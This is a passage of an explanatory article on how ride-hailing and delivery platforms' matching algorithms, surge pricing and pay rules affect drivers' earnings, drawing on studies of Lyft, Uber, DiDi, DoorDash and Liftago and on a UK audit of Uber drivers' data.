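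A driver's advantages over a day add up to the day's earnings minus the value of the state in which the driver logged on, because each trip ends in the state where the next begins and the intermediate values cancel out. The Oakland driver who made $300 has a total of +$75, and the one who made $150 has −$75. Starting values are fixed by the time matching begins, so choosing the matches with the highest total weight is roughly the same as maximising the combined earnings of all drivers.

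Azagirre and colleagues define the reward as the driver's earnings when they introduce the model, but as the trip fare when they give the formulas. If drivers keep a fixed percentage of the fare, both definitions give the same best matches, because scaling every weight by the same number doesn't change them. The best matches can differ once a company sets fares and pay separately. Sam Vance's Uber trip in Columbus, for example, cost the customer $30 and paid $14. An algorithm that maximises fares would rank it above a $25 trip that paid the driver $18, while one that maximises earnings would rank the $25 trip higher.

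### What Lyft measured

Lyft ran the switchbacks in all its cities in 2021. The share of requests for which it couldn't find a driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of completed rides with a five-star rating rose by 1%. Using internal models, Lyft estimated the added revenue at more than $30 million a year, and it adopted the algorithm everywhere that year.

The published table of results has no row for driver earnings, although the algorithm's stated purpose is to raise them. Azagirre and colleagues write that drivers got "higher earnings opportunities". Kellogg Insight's *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a “Win-Win-Win”* (2023) reports a corresponding increase in drivers' earnings, also without a figure. Sébastien Martin, a co-author of the paper, told the magazine that there was "literally no downside" and that the improvement came from keeping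 drivers busier. A gain for the average driver is plausible, since more trips per hour should mean more pay per hour if pay per trip doesn't fall.

Average earnings can rise while some drivers lose a lot. Suppose 100 drivers each earn $20 an hour, and a new algorithm raises 60 of them to $24 and lowers the other 40 to $15. Combined earnings rise 2%, from $2,000 to $2,040 an hour, so the change is an improvement if the objective is to maximise total earnings, even though 40 drivers lose a quarter of their income.

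Lyft's formula doesn't prevent wide gaps in drivers' earnings, because it counts a dollar the same whoever earns it. The driver's state leaves out earnings so far, so the formula treats someone who has made $40 after six hours the same as someone who has made $200, if they are in the same place. Other researchers have simulated objectives that do take past earnings into account. Lyft's algorithm could still narrow the gaps by accident, since its weights favour drivers stuck in quiet areas. Figures on the spread of earnings would show whether the gaps narrow or widen.

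A switchback can supply only part of that information. Lyft could compare how unequal earnings were within blocks under each algorithm. But every driver worked under both algorithms each week, so the test could not show directly whether the same drivers would lose out every week under the new algorithm.

Martin also said that a matching program that keeps changing itself makes it harder for teams inside the company to interpret their experiments. A team testing a new pricing rule, for example, wants everything else to stay constant.

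### DiDi and Uber

The idea of modelling one driver at a time goes back to a 2018 DiDi paper by Zhe Xu and colleagues. *Ride-hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning*, by Qin, Tang and colleagues, describes how the company's system developed. The system aimed to maximise drivers' total income and keep pickups short, but DiDi avoided using the trip price as the matching weight. When requests outnumber drivers, weighting by price sends drivers to the most expensive trips, however far away, and repeatedly passes over people who want short rides. The basic version minimised pickup distance. The learned version divided the city into hexagons and the day into periods of a few minutes, and estimated the value of each combination from past trips.

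At DiDi, drivers got a predetermined percentage of the price, so maximising their total income also maximised DiDi's commission. Qin and colleagues could therefore use the price as the reward without choosing between drivers' income and the commission. They also assumed that the number of drivers and their hours were fixed, so drivers could spend more time with passengers only by spending less time idle or travelling to pickups.

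INFORMS's *Increasing ride-share efficiency* reports that DiDi's system in 20 Chinese cities raised total driver income and the shares of requests assigned and completed by up to 2%. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) describes a later DiDi algorithm that raised total driver income by over 1.3% in A/B tests. A separate analysis after full launch found improvements of up to 5.3% in the main performance measures.

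Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* explains that the company chose a slower form of learning for the sake of stability, because its decisions move real people around. Every week, Uber retrains a neural network on recent driver records, including periods of waiting, which count as zero reward. A trip to a place where drivers tend to get stranded therefore loses value. Uber factors these predicted values into its ranking of possible matches, and the system automatically relies on them less if they drift too far from what drivers actually earn.

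In switchback experiments, Uber's version raised driver earnings by 0.52% and reduced rider cancellations by 2.2%. It now runs in more than 400 cities. Uber doesn't specify whether the earnings figure is hourly or how the gain varied among drivers. If it is hourly, a driver making $25 an hour would gain 13 cents an hour.

### Recent tests in Brazil and at DoorDash

Two experiments published in 2026 show in more detail how the choice of objective affects workers. *EXHOLD* (Liu, Wan and Lu, 2026) tested a program at DiDi that decides how long to hold back a possible match in case a better one appears. The program sorts each driver-passenger pair into a tier by how badly the match is likely to turn out, and holds back the worse tiers longer. During training, it earns one point for a completed trip and loses points for a cancellation. It loses more when a passenger cancels than when a driver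 does, because DiDi finds passengers' bad experiences harder to predict from its data.

The test alternated 30-minute blocks in five Brazilian cities for 21 days from December 21, 2025. Trip completion rose by 0.49% and driver income by 0.50%. Liu and colleagues also tried other penalties:

| Heavier penalty on | Trip completion | Driver income | Passenger cancellations after acceptance | Driver cancellations after acceptance |
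|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger cancellations (adopted) | +0.49% | +0.50% | −1.99% | −0.92% |
| Neither | +0.25% | +0.18% | −1.45% | −0.97% |
| Driver cancellations | +0.33% | +0.43% | −1.20% | −1.06% |

Drivers made the most money under the rule that gave their own cancellations less weight, probably because it led to more completed trips. The differences are small, though, and even the adopted rule's effect on driver cancellations could be due to chance.

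A cruder version, which held back only the worst matches for a fixed 10 seconds, reduced driver income by 2.38%. Holding them for 30 seconds reduced it by 3.30%. These were also live tests, so the drivers working in those blocks actually earned less.

Income rose by between 0.37% and 0.63% in the five cities with the full program, but Liu and colleagues report neither hourly earnings nor differences between drivers. Each switchback interval lasted thirty minutes, much less than the two to three hours that Lyft's market took to settle. Holding a match for a few seconds probably disturbs drivers' locations less than Lyft's algorithm does, but some carryover between intervals is likely. Hu and Wager stress that a switchback estimates the effect for the period in which it ran, and this experiment ran over Christmas and New Year.

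DoorDash tested an algorithm that adjusts the objective of its dispatch program. The program weighs fast delivery against batching, in which one courier carries several orders. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (Wu, Hou and Xie, 2026) describes a learned policy that multiplies the weight on speed by between 0.8 and 1.2 for each restaurant or shop, about every 20 seconds. The policy's inputs are outstanding orders, available couriers and how long couriers are waiting for food. Its reward falls as the customer's total wait increases and as the courier spends more time on an order than the direct trip would take.

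Over two weeks, DoorDash randomly assigned about 4,000 regions to the old or new method every two hours. The share of orders that were batched rose by about half a percentage point from 47.5%. Couriers spent an average of 1.3 seconds less per order, out of more than 19 minutes, and 0.9 seconds less waiting at the pickup. The change in delivery time was too small to distinguish from zero.

Wu and colleagues count the seconds saved as an efficiency gain but do not report what couriers earned. They measure time from when a courier accepts an order, which leaves out time spent waiting for orders. If the numbers of orders and logged-in couriers stay the same, less time per order means more time waiting for the next one. Couriers gain only if they get more orders or if each order pays at least as much as before.

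Interference may also return when regions are this small, since a courier can easily cross into one running the other method. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists complex interactions across regions, strong carryover and rapid change among the conditions that can make switchbacks unsuitable.

### The surge map

Companies also influence drivers by showing them where prices are high. An accident at Uber made it possible to measure this influence. In ten major cities, the surge-price map failed for some drivers while others could still see it. Lu, Frazier and Kislev (2018) compared how the two groups' behaviour changed, a method known as difference-in-differences. It removes lasting differences between the groups and the effect of anything that affects both, such as rain.

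The map accounted for 10% to 60% of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves, and drew them towards areas with higher surge. It raised revenue on surged trips by up to 70%. This increase is much larger than the gains from better matching, but it applies only to surged trips and excludes the cost of driving to the surge and of arriving after it has ended.

The comparison has the same weakness as an A/B test with shared drivers. During the outage, drivers who could see the map faced less competition for surged trips because some of their rivals could not see it. When everyone can see it, more drivers head for the same place and the surge fades sooner. The 70% figure may therefore overstate what drivers as a group gain from the map.

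Riders benefit when surge pricing draws drivers to busy areas. In *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, Hall, Kendrick and Nosko found that riders waited an average of 2.6 minutes after a sold-out concert at Madison Square Garden, with surge pricing in effect. When surge pricing failed one New Year's Eve, expected waits reached 8 minutes and a quarter of requests went unfilled, though the two nights surely differed in other ways too.

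The evidence on surge pricing as a whole is less favourable for drivers. An early version of Castillo's Houston study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Who benefits from Uber surge pricing?* (2019), estimated that surge reduced drivers' gains from working by 1.63% of gross revenue, compared with a uniform price. It put riders' gains at 6.52%, well above Castillo's later estimate, so the figure for drivers may also have changed. A study in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, covered in the South China Morning Post's *Does surge pricing really help ride-sharing drivers earn more?*, found that surge helped part-time drivers, who could pick the best hours, but reduced full-time drivers' earnings.

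Drivers can also choose the wrong place to wait because they lack information. According to J-PAL's *Errors, Efforts, and Earnings*, taxi drivers in many cities queue too much at airports, where they earn considerably less per hour than by cruising. This is hard to reconcile with models that assume drivers know exactly what they could earn elsewhere. A randomised trial with 9,000 taxi drivers is testing whether AI advice helps, and whether the queueing reflects mistaken beliefs or a preference for easier work.

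### Responses that take weeks

Discarding a few hours of data corrects for drivers being in the wrong place, but not for people changing their habits. Hu and Wager's proofs assume that each decision's effect fades quickly, so they don't cover effects that build up or persist. A driver deciding whether to keep working for Lyft next month has experienced both algorithms in alternation and responds to the mixture. Such decisions can undo a measured gain, because if higher earnings attract more drivers, each driver gets fewer trips. After Uber raised its base fares, hourly earnings took about two months to settle, far longer than any block in these tests.

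Uber has built a system to estimate how its food-delivery customers respond over the long term. Qiu, Kuang and colleagues (2026) explain in *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* why short tests can mislead. If couriers are busy 75% of the time instead of 90%, the courier cost per delivery is immediately about 20% higher at the same hourly earnings. Customers keep ordering because their food arrives on time, but this benefit takes months to appear.

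The system compares the later orders of customers whose food came late with those of customers whose food came on time, adjusting for characteristics such as time of day and order size. It assumes that delays are random among orders that share these characteristics. It then estimates how a small change in the rate of delays would affect customers in the long run. Uber keeps its real results confidential. Qiu and colleagues instead demonstrate the method in a simulated market, where estimates that ignore customers' changing behaviour generally differ from the true effect by a factor of about ten.

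The rollout of Lyft's 70% guarantee is the closest thing to a long experiment on drivers. Lyft introduced it in major markets three months before the rest of the country, and Li and colleagues used the delay to study about 75,000 drivers in and around Los Angeles. Drivers came under the guarantee once they finished a trip in the Los Angeles market. Their weekly hours rose by 8.6% to 33.3%, depending on the statistical method, and they also earned more per hour and per trip.

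Hours worked here include only the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the rider, because the data did not show when drivers were waiting. If a driver stays logged in for ten hours a week but spends seven of them on trips instead of six, she counts as working 17% more. Hourly earnings also leave out waiting time, so they overstate what drivers make per hour logged in.

The rollout was also not random. Someone who drives a lot is more likely to end up in Los Angeles and come under the guarantee. Li and colleagues reduce this problem by reweighting the groups and comparing drivers just inside the boundary with drivers just outside it. They cannot fully separate the effect of the guarantee from that of the new information about each fare, since both were introduced together. Their preliminary results suggest that drivers who also worked for other apps responded more strongly, so part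 of Lyft's gain in hours probably came from its competitors.

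## What company data show after prices and pay change

Lyft changed its pay rule once, in two waves, while Uber changed its fares many times in the mid-2010s, in different cities and weeks. Uber's records show what riders and drivers did for months after these changes. In *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023) followed 36 American cities through the changes for 138 weeks, from June 2014 to January 2017. Hall and Knoepfle worked for Uber and owned shares in it.

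### What happens after a fare rise

At the time, drivers still received the fare minus a service fee. Hall and colleagues tracked the price of a typical trip, 6 miles in 16 minutes without surge. Uber changed this price more than once in every city. Cuts were more common than increases and usually larger, and the largest cut was 40%.

A simple comparison of expensive and cheap cities would mix up the effect of the fare with everything else that differs between, say, New York and Tucson. Hall and colleagues therefore estimated

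$$\log y_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta \log b_{it} + g_i t + d_t + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

Here $y_{it}$ is an outcome, such as the typical wait, in city $i$ and week $t$, and $b_{it}$ is the price of the typical trip. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for lasting differences between cities, $g_i t$ for a steady trend in each city, and $d_t$ for anything that affects all cities in the same week, such as a holiday. The last term is the unexplained remainder. The estimate of interest is $\beta$, the percentage change in the outcome that follows a 1% change in the trip price.

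After a 10% fare rise, riders' waits fell by about 6%, the average surge multiplier by 2%, and the total time passengers spent in cars by 2.5%. Utilisation fell by about 7%. In this study, utilisation is the share of a driver's time online spent with a passenger in the car, so the drive to the pickup doesn't count as utilised time. Drivers' hourly earnings, before their own costs, rose by 0.7%, too little to distinguish from zero.

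These numbers fit together because a driver's hourly earnings are the product of four things:

$$\text{hourly earnings} = \text{driver's share} \times \text{base fare} \times \text{surge} \times \text{utilisation}.$$

The base fare here is per hour with a passenger. If the driver's share stays the same, a 10% fare rise increases hourly earnings by only about 0.3% (1.10 × 0.98 × 0.93 ≈ 1.003).

The timing shows how this happens. Suppose a driver has a passenger for half of each hour and earns 80 cents a minute during that time.

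| | Before the rise | Just after | Two months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes with a passenger | 30 | 30 | 27.9 |
| Pay per minute with a passenger | $0.80 | $0.88 | $0.86 |
| Earnings for the hour | $24.00 | $26.40 | $24.06 |
| Rider's wait | 5 min | 5 min | 4.7 min |

At first the driver does the same work for more money. In the data, hourly earnings were up by about 6% in the first week after the rise, so some of the adjustment had probably begun by then. By the eighth week, the gain had shrunk to about 1%. In the week-by-week estimates, utilisation had fallen by closer to 10% than 7% at that point, but the pattern is the same.

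Utilisation falls because the higher fare puts off some riders and attracts drivers. Suppose drivers work 1,000 hours and have passengers for 500 of them. After the fare rise, they have passengers for 487.5 hours, which takes about 1,048 hours of work at the new utilisation of 46.5%. Hall and colleagues call this business stealing because drivers working the extra hours mostly take trips from drivers who were already there.

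An existing driver therefore benefits mainly during the adjustment. If the gain shrinks steadily from 6% to 1% over eight weeks, someone who works 40 hours a week at $24 an hour makes about $270 extra. Fare cuts had similar effects in reverse. Hourly earnings fell, then recovered because drivers cut back their hours and the remaining hours were busier. Drivers who depended on the income bore the loss until earnings recovered.

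Drivers as a group did work more hours after a fare rise, which Hall and colleagues take as a sign that driving had become at least slightly more attractive. Riders travelled less even though cars arrived sooner, so the shorter wait didn't make up for the higher price. In the paper's model, riders and drivers both want a rise if fares are low enough, and both want a cut if fares are high enough. Uber's fares lay between those points, where any change helps one side and hurts the other.

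The main weakness of this evidence is that Uber chose where to change fares. If it cut them in cities where it expected demand to fall, a study could wrongly attribute the fall to the cut. Hall and colleagues found no sign that outcomes were already changing before fares did, and Uber made its big January cuts in warm cities as well as cold ones. Leaked spreadsheets described in the press also suggest that Uber did little forecasting. They calculated how many more trips a driver would need after a cut to earn the same as before, without accounting for how drivers and riders might respond.

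### Tests that end too soon

If Uber had tested the 10% fare rise with a switchback in four-hour blocks, like those Lyft used for its matching algorithm, drivers would have earned up to 10% more per hour in the blocks with the higher fare. Hardly anyone would have signed up to drive, or rearranged their week, for a fare that might end within hours. Analysts would have reported a large rise in hourly earnings that would have disappeared by two months after the launch.

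Eight-week blocks would solve this, but a year has only six of them, so it would take many years to get a reliable answer from a single city. Uber's fare history is informative because fares changed at different times in dozens of cities, which could then be compared with one another.

Another option is to raise pay for a random 1% of drivers and keep it higher for months. These drivers have time to change their habits, but interference returns. Even if they all work much more, they are too few to reduce the number of trips for everyone else, so they keep most of the raise. When all drivers get the raise, they lose most of it because they work more and each gets fewer trips per hour.

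Drivers might keep more of the gain from a better matching algorithm than from a fare rise, because better matching doesn't discourage riders. Lyft's 70% guarantee offers some support. Li and colleagues found that the extra driving hours led more riders to open the app and a larger share of requests to end in a ride, so the additional drivers had more trips to share. But their data leave out drivers' waiting time, which would show whether longer waits diluted drivers' gains.

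### Surge pricing and the price level

Researchers can also measure quick and slow responses separately and combine them in a model of the whole market. Castillo (2025) did this with Uber data in *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* to estimate how surge pricing affects each party.

An earlier draft, Castillo (2020), describes the setting, central Houston in March and April 2017. The data cover about half a million trips and track riders and drivers every few seconds while their apps are open. Uber was the only ride-hailing platform because Lyft had left Houston over a city rule requiring drivers to be fingerprinted. Drivers had a passenger 46% of the time and spent another 21% on the way to a pickup, so utilisation was 46% or 67%, depending on whether driving to a pickup counts.

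Castillo measured quick responses by using Uber's rounding of its surge multipliers. If the algorithm rounds to the nearest tenth, for instance, riders see 1.2 when it calculates 1.24 and 1.3 when it calculates 1.26. Conditions are nearly identical, so any difference in how many people request a ride must come from the price. Estimates of slow responses, such as how many drivers log in when they expect to earn more, came from longer experiments by Uber and other economists. Castillo then simulated Houston with surge pricing and with one price level for every time and place.

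Surge pricing raised total welfare by 2.15% of gross revenue. For every $100 of fares, riders gained $3.57, drivers lost 98 cents and Uber's current profit fell by 50 cents. The small remainder is probably sales tax, which the draft includes in the total. Riders' gain is the most they would have paid minus what they paid, allowing for time spent waiting. Drivers' gain is what they earn beyond the amount that makes working worthwhile.

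The draft explains why riders gain so much more than drivers. Surge pricing saves time for both, but riders value a minute much more highly because they are often trying to catch a flight or keep an appointment. Drivers' time was worth their hourly earnings after costs, which were only slightly above the minimum wage. When there aren't enough cars, surge pricing also gives them to the riders willing to pay most, rather than to those who happen to be near a free driver, as a uniform price would. Drivers gain nothing from this because, in the model, the only difference between passengers that matters to them is the distance to the pickup.

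The third reason is that surge pricing lets Uber charge less on average, whereas a uniform price has to be high all week to prevent wild goose chases. Lower prices benefit riders but hurt drivers and Uber, because each received a share of the fare.

Drivers' loss from surge pricing therefore depends on what Uber would charge without it. Castillo assumes Uber would choose the uniform price best for riders, which is higher than the average price with surge. Drivers and Uber do slightly better with surge in the draft's simulations that keep the average price the same under both systems. A city that banned surge pricing would help drivers only if Uber then raised its ordinary fares.

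Uber kept a pricing rule that lowered its profit. Castillo's explanation is that the company cared more about keeping riders than about profit in any given month. A rider who gets a quick, cheap trip is more likely to come back, and Uber was still losing money in pursuit of growth. The draft offers some evidence for this explanation. Uber's overall price level in Houston was far below the level that would have maximised current profit and almost exactly at the level that was best for riders.

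This is an inference about Uber's objective from its prices, and other explanations would also fit. Lyft returned to Houston in May 2017, a few weeks after the data end, and Uber might have kept fares low to discourage that. Uber may also have applied a national pricing policy suited to cities where it did have a rival. In either case, the algorithm's effect on drivers and riders depended on the general price level, which Uber set separately. A company under more pressure to show a profit could run the same surge algorithm at higher fares.

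### Different drivers under the same rule

Castillo found that drivers who work long hours lose most from surge pricing, especially women. According to the draft, drivers earn more in busy hours and less in quiet hours with surge than they would under a uniform price. Someone who drives 50 hours a week can't spend all of them at peak times, which is a likely reason for the losses.

Surge pricing had a similar effect when a platform in China actually introduced it. The platform started in Guangzhou on October 11, 2019, and followed in the comparable city of Shenzhen two months later. Wei Miao, Christopher Tang and colleagues used the two-month gap to compare drivers in the two cities, using data on 17,400 drivers and 4.4 million rides. The platform paid drivers 80% of the fare and no bonuses, so their earnings were easy to calculate.

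Tang reports in the South China Morning Post that part-time drivers, who worked 1.4 days a week on average, increased their hours by 17% and their weekly earnings by 21.3%. Full-time drivers, who worked more than five days, reduced their hours by 2% and earned 7.8% less. Per hour, part-timers therefore earned about 4% more and full-timers about 6% less.

The article's headline figure, a 13.7% rise in average weekly earnings, overstates how much drivers gained from surge pricing. Weekly earnings rose 21.3% for part-timers, who made up 74% of drivers, and fell 7.8% for full-timers. Since 0.74 × 21.3 − 0.26 × 7.8 = 13.7, the figure appears to be an average of percentage changes that counts a person who drives one day a week as much as one who drives six. If both groups originally earned the same per day and full-timers worked five days a week, total driver earnings rose by only about 5%.

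Competition explains much of the difference between the groups. UCLA Anderson Review's *Surge Pricing's Benefits Go to a Subset of Ride-Hailing Drivers* reports that about 20% more drivers worked peak hours in Guangzhou than in Shenzhen after the change. Drivers completed fewer trips and earned less per day. They made up for it by working more days, but full-timers had few days left to add. A driver who took a surge trip out of the busy area also had to accept a lower fare there or drive back without a passenger.

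UCLA Anderson Review compares this to older findings that taxi drivers aim for a target income and work longer when pay is poor. That explanation doesn't fit the part-timers well, since their hourly earnings went up. They may have driven more because it paid better. Hall and colleagues also cite two studies of Uber drivers that found no sign of income targets.

Pay can differ between groups even if the formula contains nothing about them. Cook, Diamond and colleagues (2021) studied more than a million Uber drivers in the United States and found that men earned roughly 7% more per hour than women, although Uber's pay formula didn't take gender into account. Experience on the platform, where drivers worked, and how fast they drove together explained the entire gap.

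A pay formula based on miles and minutes rewards speed. Suppose a driver gets 90 cents a mile and 15 cents a minute for a 6-mile trip. A driver who takes 16 minutes earns $7.80, or $29.25 per hour with a passenger. One who takes 15 minutes earns $7.65, or $30.60 per hour. If that difference in speed holds over many trips, the faster driver earns nearly 5% more per hour with a passenger.

Drivers earn more with experience because they learn where and when to work and which trips to avoid. Those who stay longer or drive more hours each week learn more, and if more of them are men, men earn more on average. Incentive-compatible pay would reduce the part of this advantage that comes from choosing trips.

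Location is harder to interpret as a free choice. Cook and colleagues attribute it to "preferences and constraints", mainly where drivers live and to a lesser extent safety. A woman who avoids a lucrative district at 2 a.m. because she feels unsafe there earns less, even though the pay formula treats her the same as everyone else. Removing gender from the formula's inputs would not help her. The platform would first have to measure earnings by gender to find the gap, then change what it pays for or make the district safer to work in.

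### Setting fares and pay separately

In Houston and Guangzhou, drivers got a set share of the fare, so a change in price affected both riders and drivers. Liftago, a ride-hailing platform in Prague, let drivers set the price. It typically sent each request to four nearby taxi drivers, who each made an offer. The rider chose one based on price, wait, car and driver rating, and Liftago took 10%.

In *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time*, Buchholz, Doval and colleagues (2025) used 1.9 million of these requests to estimate what each rider would pay for a shorter wait. The average was $13.21 an hour, and the quarter of riders who valued time most would pay about 3.5 times as much as the quarter who valued it least. They used drivers' bids to estimate how much a driver would need to be paid to accept each trip. They then simulated what would happen if Liftago set fares and pay itself, which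 it never did.

Under a uniform pricing rule that ignored riders' personal histories, Liftago's profit nearly tripled, while driver profits fell by 74% and riders' surplus by 36%. The share of requests that ended in a trip dropped from 62.6% to 47.1%, according to *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, a summary by the same researchers in Microeconomic Insights. Most of the harm in the study comes from uniform pricing, before Liftago uses any personal data.

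Compared with uniform pricing, basing each rider's price on that person's past choices reduced riders' total surplus by 2.5% but left 62.5% of riders better off. It also raised driver profits by 11% and total welfare by 5.2%. An invented example shows how most riders can gain while riders as a whole lose. Three people want the same trip, which costs the platform $6 in driver pay. If the platform must charge them all the same price, $14 is the most profitable.

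| Most the rider would pay | Uniform price | Rider's gain | Personalised price | Rider's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $14 | $6 | $19 | $1 |
| $14 | $14 | $0 | $13 | $1 |
| $8 | No trip | $0 | $7 | $1 |

Personalised prices make two of the three riders better off, but the riders' combined gain falls from $6 to $3. The platform's profit rises from $16 to $21, and drivers get three trips instead of two. In Prague, the simulated surplus of the riders least sensitive to price and waiting fell by about half.

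Buchholz and colleagues also tried charging all riders more for closer cars. Liftago's profit was 0.9% higher than under uniform pricing, which was a good part of what it could gain from knowing how each rider felt about waiting, and riders were slightly better off. Platforms can do this without using any customer's history, and Uber and Lyft already offer discounts to riders who are willing to wait.

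The simulations probably overstate how much drivers would lose on a large platform. They assume that no driver leaves, because Liftago provided only a small part of drivers' income. If a company that provided most of its drivers' income cut their profits by three quarters, many would quit, and the company would have to raise pay to keep enough cars on the road. Uber's fare changes show that much of this kind of adjustment can happen within two months.

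### What company records leave out

An app records what it pays a driver but not what the driver spends. Hall and colleagues estimated drivers' costs at 30 cents a mile and found that drivers went about 30% slower without a passenger, which implies around 18 miles an hour with a passenger and 12.6 without. The driver in the earlier example would cover about 15 miles in an hour and keep roughly $19.40 of the $24. Castillo's draft uses Uber's internal estimate for Houston, 26 cents a mile, which would leave the driver about 60 cents more. Either estimate may not fit a particular driver with an old car or an expensive loan.

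Each company also has data only from its own app. Suppose a driver works eight hours with both Uber and Lyft open, carries passengers for three hours on each, and waits for the remaining two hours. Both apps pay $30 an hour for time with passengers, and the driver goes offline on one while carrying a passenger for the other. Each company records five hours online, three of them with passengers, so it calculates 60% utilisation and $18 an hour. Across both apps, the driver is busy 75% of the time and makes $22.50 an hour.

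Hall and colleagues found no evidence that Uber's local market share affected their results, but competition was weak or absent in many of their cities. Castillo chose Houston because Uber had no competitor there, and says the effects of surge might differ where Uber has one. Li and colleagues had data only on Lyft trips, so they couldn't directly observe hours that drivers shifted from Uber to Lyft.

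The companies also decide who gets data. Hall and colleagues' contract let nobody review their manuscript before release, and Li and colleagues state that Lyft didn't pay them. Such arrangements protect a study's results once it is under way, but a company can still decline to support research that might embarrass it. Outsiders would not learn of the refusal, so they cannot tell how much the selection of published studies favours the companies. Some results that hurt a company's image do get published, such as the losses to Houston's drivers.

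Checking published results is difficult too. Castillo's journal allowed part of the Uber data to stay private, so other researchers can run the code only on a synthetic dataset that isn't designed to reproduce the findings. The studies of Uber's fares and surge pricing cover the period only up to 2017, when drivers' pay still depended on distance, time and surge. Most evidence on what happened after Uber began setting pay trip by trip comes from outside the company, including the audit of drivers' earnings in Britain.

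## Outside audits of driver pay and rider fares

Drivers in Britain can obtain some of these records because the law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, makes the requests on drivers' behalf. Binns and colleagues worked with it for two years and analysed the data Uber provided on 258 drivers, which covers more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

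A typical reply contained 40 to 45 files from different parts of Uber's systems. The files had no shared trip number, so the researchers matched payments to trips by their times. They also lost a year of fares, because from February 2022 to February 2023 the column that had held the passenger's fare did not match what passengers paid. The gap ended when Uber introduced dynamic pay in London. The researchers could still follow hourly pay through that change, but their last take-rate figures from before it date from the start of 2022.

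### Paid time and waiting time

Binns and colleagues calculated hourly pay in two ways. One counts all the time a driver is logged in and available, the definition of working time the UK Supreme Court upheld in 2021. The other, which Uber prefers, leaves out standby time. They adjusted both figures for inflation but did not subtract drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance.

| Average pay per hour | Year before dynamic pay | Year after | Change |
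|---|---|---|---|
| All time logged in and available | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Only time driving to a pickup or on a trip | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Dividing the first row by the second roughly gives utilisation, counting the drive to the pickup as utilised time. Utilisation fell from 60% to 53%. If it had stayed at 60%, lower hourly pay for busy time would have cost drivers about 66p per logged-in hour. The other £2.48 of the £3.14 loss came from extra waiting. In most months from 2023 on, drivers spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers.

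After Uber cut its American fares in the 2010s, drivers worked fewer but busier hours. British drivers became less busy, even though their pay for busy time had fallen slightly. At a workshop with the researchers, drivers blamed the recruitment of more drivers, and one mentioned 10,000 new drivers on the road. Fares also rose after the change, which would have put off some passengers. Records from 258 drivers are not enough to determine the cause, because they don't show how many other drivers were logged in or how many people wanted a ride.

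The choice of measure matters when setting an objective for the system, because a manager who tracked pay for busy time would have seen a 3% fall and missed most of what drivers lost.

### A stable average and a bigger cut

Before the change, Uber took 25% of every fare. Afterwards its share still averaged 25% across trips, but the median rose to 29%. Drivers often got 50% to 60% of the fare and sometimes less than half. On other trips, Uber lost money because the driver got more than the passenger paid.

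An invented example shows how the average can stay the same while Uber keeps more money.

| Passenger's fare | Driver's pay with a fixed 25% cut | Driver's pay with a variable cut | Uber's variable cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| £6 | £4.50 | £6.30 | −5% |
| £10 | £7.50 | £7.50 | 25% |
| £14 | £10.50 | £9.10 | 35% |
| £30 | £22.50 | £16.50 | 45% |

The four variable cuts average 25%, and their median is 30%. But Uber keeps £20.60 of the £60 in fares, compared with £15 under the fixed cut. The average gives the £6 trip the same weight as the £30 trip, and Uber takes its largest percentage from the £30 trip.

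Binns and colleagues looked for this shift by calculating Uber's surplus for each hour on a trip, meaning what passengers pay minus what the driver gets. It averaged £8.47 from January 2020 to February 2022 and £11.70 from March 2023 to October 2024, an increase of 38%. Uber pays its other costs out of this surplus, so it is not profit.

Part of the increase probably has nothing to do with dynamic pay. Uber took only 20% during 2020, which lowers the earlier figure. If trips were spread evenly over those 26 months, the earlier surplus would have been about 10% higher had Uber taken 25% throughout. Prices in Britain also rose sharply between the two periods, and Binns and colleagues don't mention adjusting the surplus for inflation, though they did adjust pay.

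Binns made a stronger claim in the University of Oxford's *Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse off* (2025): "the more the customer pays, the less the driver actually earns per minute." The published chart doesn't quite establish this, because it groups trips by Uber's cut, not by fare. Suppose passengers pay either £1 or £2 a minute, drivers get either 60p or 90p, and the two amounts are unrelated. Uber's cut is smallest, at 10%, when the passenger pays £1 and the driver gets 90p. It is largest, at 70%, when the passenger pays £2 and the driver gets 60p. A chart arranged by Uber's cut would therefore seem to show that high fares go with low pay. Grouping trips by fare would test the claim better.

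Uber had already answered press reports of cuts as high as 47% by saying that this was "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that its take rate had been stable for years. The unchanged 25% average supports that. Binns and colleagues also count discounts differently from Uber. If a passenger gets £2 off a £20 fare and the driver gets £14, they use the full fare and count £6, or 30%, as Uber's cut, while Uber subtracts the discount and counts £4.

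### Drivers who stayed throughout

An average across all drivers can also change because different people are driving, and in this sample the drivers who joined after the change earned more per hour than the others. Binns and colleagues therefore separately analysed 114 drivers who had records for every month from a year before the change to a year after it. These drivers' average pay per logged-in hour fell from £18.52 to £17.07, with 93 worse off and 21 better off. The figures appear not to be adjusted for inflation, in which case some of the 21 also lost in real terms.

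The researchers sorted drivers by whether their pay rose or fell after the change. The two groups had earned similar amounts before it. Their pay then diverged, and partly converged again towards the end of 2024. Sorting drivers this way made some divergence inevitable, but it cannot explain why drivers whose pay fell outnumbered those whose pay rose by more than four to one.

The winners and losers worked similar hours and had similar experience. Winners accepted slightly more of the trips they were offered, and more of their trips paid them about 76% of the fare. Accepting more trips reduces waiting, so it could raise hourly pay even if Uber's software treated both groups alike.

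The sample is small compared with the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in Britain. The drivers volunteered, and those who had already had trouble with Uber may have been more likely to do so. Binns and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pay on hourly earnings or waiting time, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers were changing too. But they can attribute the wide spread of take rates to dynamic pay, because a fixed commission gives the same rate on every trip.

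### Whether experience still helps

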